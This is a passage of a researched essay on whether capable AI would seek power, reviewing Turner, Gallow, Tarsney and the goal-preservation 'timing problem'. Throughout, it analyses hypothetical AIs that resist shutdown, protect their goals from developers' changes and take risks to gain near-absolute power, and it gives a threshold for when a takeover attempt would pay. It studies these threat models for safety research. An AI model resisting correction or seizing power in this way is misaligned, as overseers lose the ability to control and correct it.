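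He compares this to his own choice between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. Different parents and a different upbringing might have changed him, but he could not easily have ended up with the two values swapped. The same is true if he could also blackmail her (−150) or murder her (−500). A crime is the best choice in 18 of the 24 ways to assign the four values to the four actions, but this doesn't give him a 75% chance of being a criminal.

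Krakovna and Kramar's result doesn't resolve this. They rearrange only the rewards that training leaves open, but they still assume a random choice among those. Suppose someone has learned to help old ladies in one town and then moves to another. Nothing that happened in the first town logically rules out a goal that favours robbing them in the second. If every goal that fits the person's experience is equally likely, robbing old ladies is as likely as helping them. But people apply what they learned to similar cases, and so do neural networks.

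The game CoinRun, which Krakovna and Kramar rightly use to show that an agent can learn the wrong goal, also illustrates this point. The agent didn't behave as if its developers had picked rewards for the new levels at random. It ran competently to the end, in keeping with one of the simplest goals that fitted its training. Someone who knew how such agents learn could have predicted that it would either go for the coin or run to the end. Predicting whether a trained agent will accept shutdown likewise requires knowing which goals its training tends to produce and how those goals extend to new situations.

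The theorem is still useful as a warning about gaps in training. If an agent never faces a choice about shutdown, or anything similar, in training, its record gives developers little reason for confidence about what it will do when it does face one. A goal that ranks shutdown above everything else the agent could do is also fairly unusual, so developers who can control an agent's goals only roughly will probably not give it such a goal unless they aim to.

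Turner and colleagues anticipated part of the objection. They say that, without other information, one should expect an arbitrary reward function to favour seeking power, but that designers usually try to choose a good one. They add that it may be hard to find a reward function that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. Thorstad replies that this difficulty is what someone would have to prove. A theorem that assumes nothing about the designers shows at most that they need to exercise some judgement.

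Turner later changed his view of how the results apply to trained systems. In a 2022 forum post, he argued that rewards change a network during training but aren't necessarily what the trained agent aims for. A theorem about the optimal policy for a reward function therefore doesn't directly describe the agent that training with that function would produce. Turner and Tadepalli cite the post and instead apply their theorem to the training process, with the reward function as the setting and the trained agent's behaviour as the outcome. They compare changing the reward function to altering the reward circuits in someone's brain, which would presumably change that person's priorities. If different rewards reliably train different goals into capable agents, then most reward functions should produce agents that seek power.

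This is the most defensible way to use the theorems, and Turner and Tadepalli present the step to real systems as speculation. But this approach still counts all reward functions equally. Developers try only a small number of them, examine the resulting agents and discard those that behave badly, so what matters is the proportion of power-seeking agents among those that pass.

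## Would an AI with randomly chosen desires lean towards power?

The power-seeking theorems count rearrangements of an agent's rewards. Gallow uses probabilities instead in *Instrumental Divergence*, a peer-reviewed article published in *Philosophical Studies* in 2024. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia. Nobody knows what she wants, so he treats her desires as randomly chosen. He assumes she pursues them with perfect rationality and asks which choices she is likely to make.

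Gallow challenges Bostrom's suggestion, in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, that existential catastrophe is the "default outcome" of creating a superintelligent machine, though he notes that Bostrom hedged this claim. For the sake of argument, Gallow assumes that Sia, his hypothetical superintelligent AI, will have desires, and that training her for a task wouldn't make her especially likely to want to do it. He thinks people can fairly question both assumptions.

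### The random draw

Gallow calls a complete way that things could turn out a world. A function D gives each world a number, which is higher the better that world satisfies Sia's desires. D serves as her utility function, and the draw that produces it satisfies three conditions:

- Equal expectations: before learning anything about Sia, we expect every world to satisfy her desires to the same degree, μ.
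- Symmetry: her value for a world is as likely to be a given amount above μ as the same amount below it.
- Independence: learning how much she likes some worlds tells us nothing about how much she likes the others.

For some results, he also assumes that every world's value is drawn from the same bell curve. The conditions are meant to express the orthogonality thesis, since if we can infer nothing about Sia's desires from her intelligence, we have no reason to favour some over others.

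It follows that if Sia has only two options, she is as likely to prefer one as the other, however different they are. Suppose μ is 5 and she values two worlds at 8 and 4. Reflecting both values around 5 gives 2 and 6, which are just as likely to be drawn and would reverse her preference. The same argument applies when the options are lotteries, so a bias can appear only when she has at least three options. Gallow counts a choice as convergent if she is more than 1/*n* likely to make it, where *n* is the number of options. This is a weak standard, because an option that she would pick 11% of the time from a list of ten would meet it.

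### Leaving less to chance

Suppose Sia can have A for sure, B for sure, or a coin flip between them. If she cares only about which one she ends up with, the flip is worth the average of the two. If A is worth 8 and B is worth 2, for example, the flip is worth 5. The average of two numbers can't exceed the larger one, so the flip is never strictly the best option, and it ties for best only when she likes A and B equally.

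Gallow thinks this way of describing the choice leaves too much out. Sia might enjoy suspense, so getting A by a coin flip and getting A directly should count as different worlds, which Sia can value differently. He calls a decision described in this much detail a grand world decision. The flip is sometimes best in such a decision, but less often than either sure thing, because its value is an average of the values of two worlds, and averages tend to be less extreme. If all the values come from the same bell curve, the flip is best about 30% of the time and each sure thing about 35%.

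In general, the spread of an option's expected utility across possible desires is proportional to

√(Σ Pₐ(*W*)²),

where Pₐ(*W*) is how likely Sia thinks a world *W* is if she takes option *A*, and the sum runs over all worlds. This quantity is 1 for an option that leads to a single world for certain, about 0.71 for the coin flip, and close to 0 for an option that spreads its probability thinly over very many worlds. A wider spread makes an option more likely to be the best of three or more, and also more likely to be the worst.

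Gallow proves a limit to this disadvantage. In a grand world decision with *n* options, each has at least a 1 in 2ⁿ⁻¹ chance of being best, which is 25% for three options and about 0.2% for ten. An extremely unpredictable option competing with nine sure things would have close to that 0.2% chance, but the chance for each sure thing would rise only from 10% to about 11%.

A bias towards choices that leave less to chance doesn't obviously favour power. Gallow points out that Sia, the hypothetical AI with randomly chosen desires, can't easily predict what she would choose after improving her own mind, so self-improvement may leave more to chance than staying as she is. If her presence is very disruptive to the world, staying alive may also leave more to chance than shutting down.

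### Keeping the same desires

Suppose Sia can either keep her present desires and choose between prizes *a* and *b*, or first adopt new desires that will make her choose *a*. If she cares only about the prize, changing her desires can never help, because she gets a worse prize if she prefers *b* and the same prize if she prefers *a*.

She might also care about whether her desires change. She could then reach three endings: keeping her desires and getting *a*, keeping them and getting *b*, or changing them and getting *a*. If the values she gives these endings come from the same distribution, each ending is equally likely to be her favourite. Two of the three involve keeping her desires, so she keeps them with probability 2/3. For example, if the values are 3, 8 and 5, she keeps her desires and takes *b*.

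Gallow expects the same mechanism to work in many other decisions, but not all. In one example, Sia wants only to press the left of two buttons as often as possible. Pressing it will make her want only to press the right one, and pressing that will make her want to press the left one again. She should still press the left button, since she could avoid the change only by never pressing it. Gallow considers desire preservation the most plausible item on Bostrom's list, but Southan, Ward and Semler deny in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality requires it.

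### Keeping more choices open

In another of Gallow's examples, Sia is offered a different prize each day. She can take it, which ends the game, or wait. Suppose there are ten prizes and she must take the last one if she gets that far. If the worlds differ only in which prize she takes and when, each prize is equally likely to be her favourite, so she waits on the first day with probability 9/10.

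Agents that plan in different ways reach the same result here for different reasons. A resolute Sia, who picks a whole plan and sticks to it, has ten plans to choose from, nine of which begin with waiting. A Sia who works backwards from her later choices compares the first prize with the best of the other nine. Gallow adds that an agent able to bind its future self, as Ulysses did by having himself tied to the mast, would behave like the resolute one.

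If the first prize were shutdown and the others were things Sia could do by staying on, this would be much the same result as Turner and colleagues got by permuting rewards. Gallow accepts that, in particular decisions, a bias towards more choices can coincide with a bias towards survival, but he denies that the two biases are the same.

His example is a game in which Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game with her alive, or play Russian roulette with a 1 in 6 chance of dying. If she survives, she gets the same choice again. With only one round, she is as likely to play as not. With two rounds, there are five possible endings. If their values are drawn from the same bell curve and Sia works backwards from the last choice, she plays the first round about 64% of the time, because only playing leads to another choice.

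The example proves his point but is a little artificial, because the safe option leaves Sia alive with nothing more to decide. An agent that stayed out of danger would normally go on making choices for the rest of its life. If the safe option also led to later choices, the bias would probably favour taking it.

### Why a bias isn't a forecast of catastrophe

None of the three biases is a general tendency to acquire resources, technology or power. Whether they would lead Sia to harm people depends on how humans affect the predictability of the future, the choices open to her and the preservation of her desires. Gallow finds each of these effects unclear.

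A future without people might be easier to predict, but a plan to eliminate them could leave a great deal to chance, because it would have to adapt to resistance that is hard to predict. Removing people might also leave Sia with fewer choices to make, because other agents force her to make decisions. People might try to change her desires, but they could also help her satisfy them.

The suggestion that other agents create choices depends heavily on how Gallow describes worlds. If Sia values each distinct history separately, every extra decision that people force on her adds histories she might like. But if she cares mainly about the final outcome, dealing with lawsuits and sabotage may only narrow her options.

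The biases can also work against each other. A commenter argued that most random goals would favour gaining more control over the world. Gallow replied that plans that begin this way are more numerous, which favours them, but less predictable, which counts against them. He had no idea which effect would be stronger.

In one small case, Sia can take a prize now or wait and choose between two others, with all values again drawn from the same bell curve. If the later prizes are certain, she waits with probability 2/3. If each is instead a lottery over 100 equally likely worlds, she waits only about 52% of the time, but this rises to about 71% if she will learn what each lottery would bring before choosing between them. Uncertainty therefore discourages Sia from seeking more options only if it lasts until she has to choose, and an AI that is good at prediction might resolve much of it before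 then.

Gallow also notes that one act can be more likely than another and still be unlikely. People asked to pick a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they are unlikely to say either. Even if Sia is somewhat more likely to exterminate humanity than to take up gardening, she may be very unlikely to do either.

Some people told Gallow that acquiring power would have such small downsides for a superintelligence that it would always do so. He replies that a downside is something an agent doesn't want, so the objection assumes something about Sia's desires. His reply is only partly convincing, because a more capable agent can get the same resources with less time and material, whatever it wants, and will therefore give up less of anything it cares about. But whether it counts harm to people as a downside does depend on its desires.

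### Do small biases add up?

A bias that looks negligible in one decision might matter to an agent that makes millions of them. A commenter on Gallow's Alignment Forum draft, *Instrumental Convergence?* (2023), made an argument of this kind, pointing out that Gallow's result about pairs of options, applied to whole plans, implies little about how good plans begin. Nearly every optimal plan might start with improving one's technology, even though any two particular plans are equally likely to be the better one.

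Gallow's prize game shows that the bias towards keeping choices open can be very large when one option closes off almost everything, as shutdown does. With ten prizes, Sia is equally likely to prefer any of them, so her best plan starts with waiting nine times out of ten. With 100 prizes, she would wait 99% of the time. Gallow's conclusion that the biases support Bostrom "at best weakly" holds only if gaining power over people doesn't open up choices in the way that waiting does.

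Sia has the same desires at every opportunity to seize power, so her chances of doing so at each one are not independent. If her desires lead her to reject the first opportunity, they will probably lead her to reject the next one unless it is much better. If she had an independent 1% chance of seizing power at each of 100 opportunities, she would do it at least once with probability 63%. That calculation applies more naturally to 100 different AI systems, each with its own randomly chosen desires, although systems that developers train in similar ways may well end up with similar desires.

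### Outcomes or whole histories?

Most of the disagreement about Gallow's results is over what Sia's random desires are about. The commenter who objected to his use of pairs proposed a model with a million time steps, in which an agent can either make small changes to the world right away or first improve its technology and then make larger ones.

A much smaller version is enough to compare the possible draws. Sia has three days to set a dial that starts at 0. On the first day she either rests or upgrades her tools. On each of the other two days she can turn the dial up or down or leave it alone. Each turn moves it by 1 without the upgrade and by 10 with it. She has nine ways to continue whether or not she upgrades, so upgrading doesn't give her more choices, and the result of each action is certain.

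| What Sia's desires are about | Upgrading is better | Resting is better | Equally good |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole history, with an independent value for each | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| The final reading, with an independent value for each | 44% | 44% | 11% |
| Getting the final reading as close as possible to a random target between −100 and 100 | 94% | 5.5% | 0.5% |

Gallow's method of drawing desires at random gives the result in the top row. The result hardly changes if Sia cares only about the final reading, because she can reach five readings, including 0, with or without the upgrade. The large bias appears only when similar readings have similar value for her. The upgrade then helps because it widens her range from between −2 and 2 to between −20 and 20.

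Several commenters objected to Gallow's independence condition for this reason. Under it, knowing that Sia loves a world with 1,000 paperclips gives us no evidence about whether she would like one with 1,001. One suggested drawing desires from a distribution in which similar worlds tend to get similar values. Tarsney also drops independence and draws utilities over final outcomes, but all rearrangements of those utilities are still equally likely, so the dial would again give an even split.

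Gallow has a good reason for including the whole history. If Sia's strongest desire is to calculate the digits of pi, she might prefer not to interrupt her calculations to turn people into computers. A model in which she cares only about the final result would exclude that preference, and he thinks the orthogonality thesis doesn't justify excluding it. But a model can include the whole history and still give similar histories similar value, so his reason doesn't justify treating their values as independent.

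The random target also builds in the assumption that Sia wants things far beyond her present reach. If the target always lay between −2 and 2, the upgrade would never help her. Gallow's own example of a modest goal is delivering a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible, which developing advanced technology would delay.

When commenters objected to his draw, Gallow asked which distribution he should have used instead. He said he had looked for the most natural one and was trying to read the instrumental convergence thesis charitably in light of orthogonality. His question is a fair challenge to anyone who claims that most possible goals favour power, because "most" has no meaning until someone specifies how to weigh the goals. But it doesn't make his own weighting correct, and the dial shows that another reasonable weighting can turn an even split into a strong preference for greater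 control.

### Does training resemble a random draw?

One commenter rejected all such weightings as arbitrary, arguing that what matters is which goals training produces. The same objection applies to the power-seeking theorems.

Gallow set this issue aside to argue on Bostrom's terms, so it counts against Bostrom's argument at least as much as Gallow's. It still limits how reassuring Gallow's results can be. He found that random desires create no general bias towards acquiring resources, but if training makes some desires far more likely than others, this finding doesn't show whether trained systems will try to acquire resources. For example, developers who reward an AI for completing long and varied projects might give it desires that are usually easier to satisfy with more resources.

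Gallow ends by calling for "more careful empirical work" on which desires future AI systems will have, if they have any. Thorstad reads Gallow's results as evidence that the argument for dangerous power-seeking needs substantial assumptions about the agents, and suggests that some of these assumptions may have to be about how developers build the systems. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026), an October preprint that tests language models at different stages of training, also treats Gallow's criticism as changing what researchers have to show but not removing the safety concern.

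## Can power be defined so that most goals favour it?

Gallow found no general bias towards power among agents with random desires, but much depends on what counts as power. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney defines power in four ways. He proves that under three of them a random agent is more likely than not to choose the option with more power, and that under the fourth it is at least as likely to choose that option as the other. He also proves that no such definition can rank every pair of options. The paper is a preprint from June 2025. Tarsney's CV from that August lists it as under review (Tarsney 2025), and no journal version seems to have appeared since.

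### Trees, lotteries and random goals

The agent in Tarsney's model moves through a decision tree. It faces a finite number of choices and chance events with fixed probabilities before reaching one of at least three final outcomes. A strategy specifies what the agent will do at every choice, which may include tossing a coin. Each strategy gives the agent a lottery over the final outcomes, so one can describe a branch of the tree by the set of lotteries the agent could get by taking it.

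Suppose an AI can influence whether a field grows wheat, barley or clover. On one branch it can choose between wheat and barley. The lotteries available there are wheat for certain, barley for certain and every random mixture of the two.

Tarsney assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, although he is sceptical of the argument that a capable AI would have to do so to avoid exploitation. He defends the assumption by arguing that it concerns how the agent pursues its goals, not what those goals are, and that it is standard in the work he discusses. Gallow also relies on standard expected utility theory.

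However, the results do need it. An agent with Allais's pattern of preferences prefers a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but prefers a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. Suppose a coin toss decides whether it wins nothing or goes on to a prize. It can fix the prize now as the 90% gamble, or wait and, if it wins the toss, choose between the gamble and the certain million. Waiting makes more lotteries available. But an agent that looks ahead knows it would take the million, so waiting amounts to a 50% chance of $1 million. It prefers the 45% chance of $5 million that it gets by fixing the prize now, so it gives up the choice. An agent that could stick to a plan would have no reason to do that.

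To model ignorance of the agent's goals, Tarsney draws its utility function at random, with utilities between 0 and 1. He places three conditions on the draw:

- Any assignment of utilities to outcomes is exactly as likely as the same utilities in a different order.
- The draw doesn't rule out any range of utility functions in advance.
- The agent almost certainly isn't indifferent between all the outcomes, since an agent like that would have no goals.

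He leaves everything else open. The utilities don't have to be independent of one another or follow any particular curve.

### Degrees of convergence and kinds of power

Suppose a random agent must choose between two branches, and a ranking places one above the other. Tarsney calls the ranking weakly convergent if the agent is always at least as likely to take the higher branch as the lower one, strictly convergent if it is always more likely to take the higher one, and absolutely convergent if it always takes the higher one with probability 1. In each case, this must hold for every draw that meets the three conditions.

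He then compares branches by their sets of lotteries. The table shows his four definitions of having more power and the strongest kind of convergence each satisfies.

| Definition | The more powerful branch's set of lotteries | Convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | Contains all of the other set, and more | Strict |
| Interiority | Surrounds the other set on every side | Absolute |
| Permuted inclusion | Contains a relabelled copy of the other set, and more | Weak |
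| Permuted interiority | Surrounds a relabelled copy of the other set | Strict |

For inclusion, the AI can choose any of the three crops on the first branch, but only wheat or barley on the second. An AI that likes clover best takes the first branch. Any other AI can get its favourite crop on either branch, so it picks a branch at random. If the AI never likes two crops equally, each crop has a 1/3 chance of being its favourite, and it takes the first branch with probability 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3.

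The general proof works the same way. No maximiser does better with the smaller set, because the larger set contains everything in it. For any lottery found only in the larger set, some utility function ranks it above everything in the smaller set, as do all utility functions sufficiently close to that one. Under the second condition, these functions together have a nonzero probability.

To illustrate interiority, suppose an AI can influence which of three crops is grown: wheat, barley or clover. On one branch it can make any crop it chooses 50% likely, leaving 25% for each of the other two. On the other branch it can make any crop 80% likely, leaving 10% for each of the other two. If it values wheat at 1, barley at 0.6 and clover at 0, the first branch is worth 0.5 + 0.15 = 0.65 and the second 0.8 + 0.06 = 0.86. The second is better for every possible goal, because it lets the AI give a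 higher probability to whichever crop it likes best.

The AI would also take a risk to gain this kind of power. It would accept up to about a 24% risk of ending up with clover, its worst outcome, to get the second branch instead of the first. The fact that one set of options includes another doesn't guarantee that an AI would take a risk to get the larger set. For example, an AI that likes wheat best wouldn't run any risk to add clover to a choice between wheat and barley.

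The other two definitions don't require the larger set to contain the outcomes in the smaller one. Tarsney reasons that, if a forecaster doesn't know what an agent wants, how much power the agent has shouldn't depend on which outcomes it can bring about. A choice between barley and clover should therefore count as more power than a guarantee of wheat. A random agent that is never indifferent between crops prefers that choice two times out of three.

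Permuted inclusion doesn't always produce a bias, though. In Tarsney's counterexample, applied to the field, clover has a 1/6 chance whatever the AI does. The first branch gives wheat a 1/2 chance and barley 1/3. The second lets the AI choose between two lotteries, one with wheat at 1/3 and barley at 1/2, the other with wheat at 1/6 and barley at 2/3. The second branch therefore contains a relabelled copy of the first, plus an extra lottery. But an AI that prefers wheat to barley takes the first branch and one that prefers barley takes the second, so the two choices are equally likely. The extra lottery is useful only to an AI that would have taken the second branch anyway.

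Permuted interiority avoids this problem. Suppose one branch gives a 50% chance of wheat and 25% each of barley and clover, and leaves the AI no further choice. On the second branch, the AI can make barley 90% likely, clover 90% likely, or wheat at most 40% likely, with the other two crops equally likely in each case. An AI that likes barley or clover best takes the second branch, but one that cares only about wheat takes the first, so the convergence isn't absolute.

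An agent that values wheat at 1, barley at 0.9 and clover at 0 also prefers the second branch, which is worth 0.86 to it, to the first, which is worth 0.725. Tarsney's proof depends on agents like this. The agent prefers the first branch to a copy with wheat and barley swapped, which is worth 0.70, but it prefers the second branch to both. A random agent is as likely to prefer the first branch to the copy as the reverse. The agents that prefer the first branch to the copy, but the second branch to the first, therefore make a random agent more likely to prefer the second branch to the first.

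### Are the results too easy?

Gallow had warned that one can define power so that it is trivially desirable. If power is the ability to pursue one's ends without incurring costs, its usefulness is obvious and uninteresting. Tarsney admits that his first two results are mathematically elementary, but argues that they should be taken seriously because they imply a willingness to run risks for power, as in the example with the 24% risk, and because they cover several items on Bostrom's list.

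Survival is the clearest case. Once an agent has been destroyed, it has only one lottery left, over what happens in its absence. If it could get the same lottery by surviving and doing nothing, survival offers everything that destruction does and usually more. New information works similarly, since an agent can always ignore what it learns and act as it would have without it. Neth's objection applies here, because an agent that isn't sure it will revise its beliefs correctly may have reason to avoid learning. Tarsney excludes that case by assuming the agent is certain it will go on maximising expected utility.

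Resources such as money or computing power would count as power in the second sense if they helped with every possible goal. Tarsney considers this the weakest of the three connections because it requires a lot of idealisation.

The argument about survival also needs assumptions, because an AI that stays on and does nothing doesn't leave the world exactly as shutdown would. It may still use electricity or frighten people, and its developers may not build the successor that would have replaced it. An AI that wanted to cure a disease might prefer the future in which a better system took over the work. Survival would then not offer every outcome that shutdown does.

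Tarsney accepts that real choices nearly always close off some possibilities and open others, so inclusion and interiority will rarely, if ever, rank an agent's options exactly. He hopes they will be useful approximations, just as theorems about free information are useful even though information is never quite free.

### Options that no ranking can settle

Tarsney proves that no single number can measure the power each branch gives in such a way that most goals favour branches with more power. Under his three conditions, no ranking of all possible decision trees is even weakly convergent.

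His proof uses a pair of branches that works for any number of outcomes. With the three crops, the pair looks like this:

- Veto: the AI rules out one crop, and the other two are equally likely.
- Boost: the AI makes one crop 60% likely, and the other two get 20% each.

An AI that values two crops at 1 and the third at 0 is easy to please, and it does better with the veto (worth 1) than with the boost (worth 0.8). An AI that values one crop at 1 and the others at 0 is hard to please, and it does better with the boost (worth 0.6) than with the veto (worth 0.5).

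Now suppose that 99% of the time the draw produces an AI very close to the easy-to-please one, with the disliked crop chosen at random, and the rest of the time it can produce anything. This draw meets all three conditions, and the AI takes the veto at least 99% of the time. If the draw usually produces hard-to-please AIs instead, the AI takes the boost at least 99% of the time. So a ranking that has to work for both draws can't place either branch above the other or rank them as equal.

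A numerical measure would still give an answer, but a forecaster could not rely on it. Tarsney considers a measure of power that takes the highest probability the agent could give each set of outcomes and averages these over all the sets. The veto scores about 0.69 and the boost 0.65, yet almost every hard-to-please AI would take the boost. Turner's formula avoids the problem only because it starts from a particular distribution of rewards.

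Forecasters often have to predict choices of this kind. A company might offer an AI either the right to block any one of the company's plans or a budget to promote one of them. Someone who knew nothing about the AI's goals couldn't say which it was more likely to choose.

A forecaster can get a prediction by making further assumptions. If the AI values its best crop at 1 and its worst at 0, it prefers the veto whenever it values the middle one at more than 1/3. Under Gallow's symmetry condition, easy-to-please agents are as common as hard-to-please ones. If all the values also come from the same bell curve, an AI takes the veto about 68% of the time. But those are assumptions about how AI systems come to have their goals. Training that rewarded one precise result and treated everything else as failure might well produce hard-to-please agents.

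### Absolute power

These gaps matter less if an agent could control almost everything. Tarsney defines absolute power as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. A maximiser with absolute power can always get its favourite outcome, so it cannot do better. A branch with absolute power therefore ranks above every branch with less, by inclusion and by permuted inclusion.

Every AI with a preference among the crops would choose absolute power over the boost. Every AI would also gain from having absolute power instead of the veto, except one that liked its two best crops equally. Near-absolute power is almost as attractive. If an AI could make any crop 99% likely, with 0.5% for each of the others, it would prefer the veto only if it valued its second choice at more than about 0.99, and then it would lose very little by choosing wrongly.

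Absolute power may be impossible in practice, and an agent would usually have to take a risk to get close to it. Let the agent's favourite outcome be worth 1, its present prospects *s* and a failed attempt *f*. If success would give it absolute power, it will try when its chance of success is greater than

(*s* − *f*)/(1 − *f*).

If an AI has no influence over the field, values the three crops at 1, 0.5 and 0, and thinks each is equally likely to be grown, then *s* = 0.5. If failure would leave it with its worst crop, it needs a chance of success above 50%. If people were already 95% likely to grow its favourite crop and would otherwise grow its worst, it would need a chance above 95%.

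This is why Tarsney thinks the forecast depends on the world that future AI enters. A superhuman agent with a good chance of near-total control would be tempted to seek it unless its prospects were already very good or the consequences of failure were severe. In a world of many competing agents, like today's, even the strongest can't hope for anything close to absolute power, and an agent that seeks more power can lose things it values, such as a quiet private life. In such a world, we could infer little about what AI systems will do from the fact that power is useful for most goals.

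He suggests that the most valuable next step would be to calculate how often a random agent would seek power when its chance of success is small and failure would leave it much worse off. This is hard because *s* and *f* in the formula both depend on the agent's goals and on how people treat it, and the three conditions barely constrain either.

### Where the disagreement lies

Much of this is compatible with Gallow's argument. The bias he describes towards keeping choices open is close to a bias towards permuted inclusion, and Tarsney's results don't imply that most agents would harm people. The most important difference is in what they count as an outcome. Gallow lets an agent care about the whole course of events, whereas Tarsney's agent cares only about the state it ends up in.

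If wheat obtained through one branch counts as a different outcome from wheat obtained through another, then no two branches share any outcomes, so no branch can include another and neither interiority relation can hold. Only permuted inclusion can still hold, and it guarantees only weak convergence. In the example where one branch offers three crops and the other two, there are now five possible histories. If the AI values them independently and from the same bell curve, it takes the larger branch 60% of the time instead of 67%. There is also no longer a guarantee that every agent would choose 80% control over 50% control, because an AI might hate taking the branch that leads to 80% control.

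Tarsney accepts that no goal is absolutely convergent if agents can have preferences about their own actions. He suspects that weaker forms of convergence still hold, because someone ignorant of an agent's values has no reason to think it more likely to dislike seeking power than to like it. This is reasonable for someone who really is ignorant of those values, but it doesn't apply to developers who train a system to dislike seeking power and have some evidence that the training worked.

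Tarsney and Thorstad disagree less than it seems. Tarsney agrees with Thorstad that theorems are limited if they describe agents as collecting discounted rewards in a particular kind of environment, and his own results cover any ranking of final outcomes in any finite tree. The interiority result also avoids the objection that rearranging an agent's values doesn't tell us what it will do, because it doesn't count rearrangements. It applies to every agent that prefers some outcomes to others, including one that only wants to help old ladies cross the street.

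But the result may not cover the choices of an agent with scruples. In Thorstad's bank example, if "someone was robbed" is part of the outcome, robbing the bank doesn't give the robber everything he could have had otherwise, plus money, because it rules out every future in which he robbed nobody. The same holds for an AI that would have to hurt people to gain power, whenever the harm is something an agent could care about. Interiority then no longer ranks the options, so the result gives no reason to expect the AI to hurt people for power.

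The Dreamland problem affects only the two definitions that relabel outcomes. If each way of counting sheep is a separate outcome, a large enough Dreamland contains a relabelled copy of everything the agent could do outside, so Dreamland counts as at least as powerful under permuted inclusion. Plain inclusion doesn't have this consequence, because counting sheep isn't the same outcome as growing wheat. It is therefore a better guide to power as people usually understand it, though it applies to fewer choices.

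Tarsney also doesn't claim that having power in his sense has to reduce anyone else's. He imagines friends ordering a pizza who would all defer to anyone who suggested different toppings. Each of them has absolute power over the order without reducing the others' power. He expects power to be at least partly rivalrous when agents want different things and won't give way, but he leaves it to others to work out when seeking power means disempowering someone else. Thorstad says this step is missing, and his 2026 preprint doesn't discuss Tarsney's paper.

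They differ most over what the argument has to establish. Thorstad wants a strong case that a wide range of agents would pursue power to the point of catastrophe. Tarsney remarks that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power should worry people. That is right, but his theorems don't show that the chance is that high. The random agent that takes the more powerful branch more than half the time is choosing between two branches that are both free and open to it. Trying to take power from people who would resist is a different choice, and its likelihood depends on the goals AI systems actually have. Tarsney doesn't argue that those goals will be anything like random, and he allows that AI systems might predictably have little interest in power.

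## Would a rational AI protect its own goals from change?

Bostrom includes keeping the same goal in his list of things that help an agent achieve almost any goal. If he is right, an AI with a flawed goal would resist its developers' attempts to replace that goal, so they would have to get it right before the AI became able to stop them.

### Why a goal seems worth protecting

Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that a self-improving system would guard its utility function. He imagined an agent that loves books until an arsonist alters it to enjoy burning them. It would then destroy books instead of collecting them, a terrible result by its original standards. Bostrom likewise argued that an agent is more likely to achieve its goals if it keeps them.

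Suppose a factory robot wants as many paperclips as possible to exist and can make 2,000 a day from Monday to Friday. On Monday evening someone offers it a pill (in practice, a software update) that will make it want staples instead from Tuesday morning. If the robot refuses, it will have made 10,000 paperclips by Friday night. If it accepts, it will have made 2,000. Judged by the goal it has on Monday, refusing is better.

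*Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, a 2020 reply to the philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig, says that a system would never choose to alter its utility function if it were intelligent enough to foresee the alteration and its only goal were to maximise that function. A robot that also aimed to please its owner might accept such a change.

An AI also has reason to protect a goal only while the goal is unfinished. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that survival is useful to a coffee-fetching AI only until it has fetched the coffee. The same is true of keeping a goal, so a robot that wanted only to make 2,000 paperclips on Monday would lose nothing if its goal changed on Tuesday. An agent might even change an unfinished goal for strategic reasons, for example if people would switch off anything that wanted only paperclips.

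### The timing problem

Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require the robot to refuse the pill. Their article, *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, appeared in the peer-reviewed journal *Philosophical Studies* in July 2025. They distinguish means-rationality (adopting suitable means to one's ends) from ends-rationality (choosing one's ends for good reasons), and argue that the instrumental convergence thesis is about means-rationality. Its supporters usually combine it with the orthogonality thesis, so they can't assume that a superintelligence would choose its ends for good reasons. Even if it did choose them that way, it might decide that its goal was worthless and drop it.

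Means-rationality requires an agent to take the means to the goals it has. Applied to the robot, the argument goes through the week like this:

- On Monday, the robot wants paperclips and makes as many as it can. It takes the pill in the evening, but it hasn't yet missed a chance to make a paperclip.
- On Tuesday morning, the pill replaces the goal, and the robot now wants staples.
- From Tuesday to Friday, the robot makes no paperclips, but it doesn't want any. It makes staples, which is the right means to the goal it has.

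So the robot never neglects the means to a goal it currently has. Southan accepts that keeping a goal normally makes an agent more likely to achieve it, and that keeping it is usually rational. But he claims that dropping it isn't irrational, because nothing in means-rationality forbids it.

The argument's name is slightly misleading. Southan explained on LessWrong that his supervisor had convinced him that timing wasn't the real issue. He reworked the argument but kept the title because the journal had already asked for revisions and he worried it might treat a retitled paper as a new one.

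### The norm behind the argument

Philosophers disagree about what means-rationality requires. Suppose someone intends to swim in a race and believes she must register to do so, but doesn't intend to register. On the narrow-scope view, she is required to register because she intends to race. On the wide-scope view, rationality forbids only this combination of attitudes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* says she can escape it by deciding to register, giving up the race, or no longer believing that she has to register. One objection to the wide-scope view is that dropping an inconvenient belief seems less rational than doing either of the others.

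The timing problem arises on either view, since neither requires someone to register for a race she has given up, or to keep wanting to race. The philosopher Joseph Raz goes further in *Instrumental Rationality*, arguing that having a goal doesn't in itself provide a reason for anything, although having worthwhile goals can affect the reasons one has. If so, wanting paperclips doesn't in itself give the robot a reason to keep wanting them, or even to make them.

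Other philosophers judge rationality over longer stretches of time. Sergio Tenenbaum, who summarises his theory in *Rational Powers in Action III*, treats both an end, such as baking a cake, and the means to it as actions that take time. Not everything the baker does in the meantime helps make the cake. A baker who keeps putting off the next step, ten minutes at a time, may end up with no cake, although no single delay ruined it. If rationality works like this, the robot may have acted irrationally over the week even if it did nothing wrong at any single moment.

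This still isn't enough to condemn taking the pill. A baker who stops wanting a cake and goes for a walk hasn't baked badly. One could add a rule that agents should stick to their plans, but decision theory can reach a verdict here without it. A robot that works backwards from its later choices foresees that if it takes the pill, it will make staples from Tuesday onwards. It refuses the pill because it judges that future by Monday's goal. The two sides disagree about whether means-rationality requires it to judge the future that way.

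### Does taking the pill fail Monday's goal?

The obvious reply to the timing problem is that the robot acts irrationally on Monday evening. Southan and his co-authors call this the delay objection. A critic on LessWrong made this objection using a simplified version of one of their examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She knows that if she doesn't press a "goal preserve" button on the first day, she will lose the goal and never finish. The critic argued that Marian is irrational when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants the wall to be blue and keeping the goal is necessary for that.

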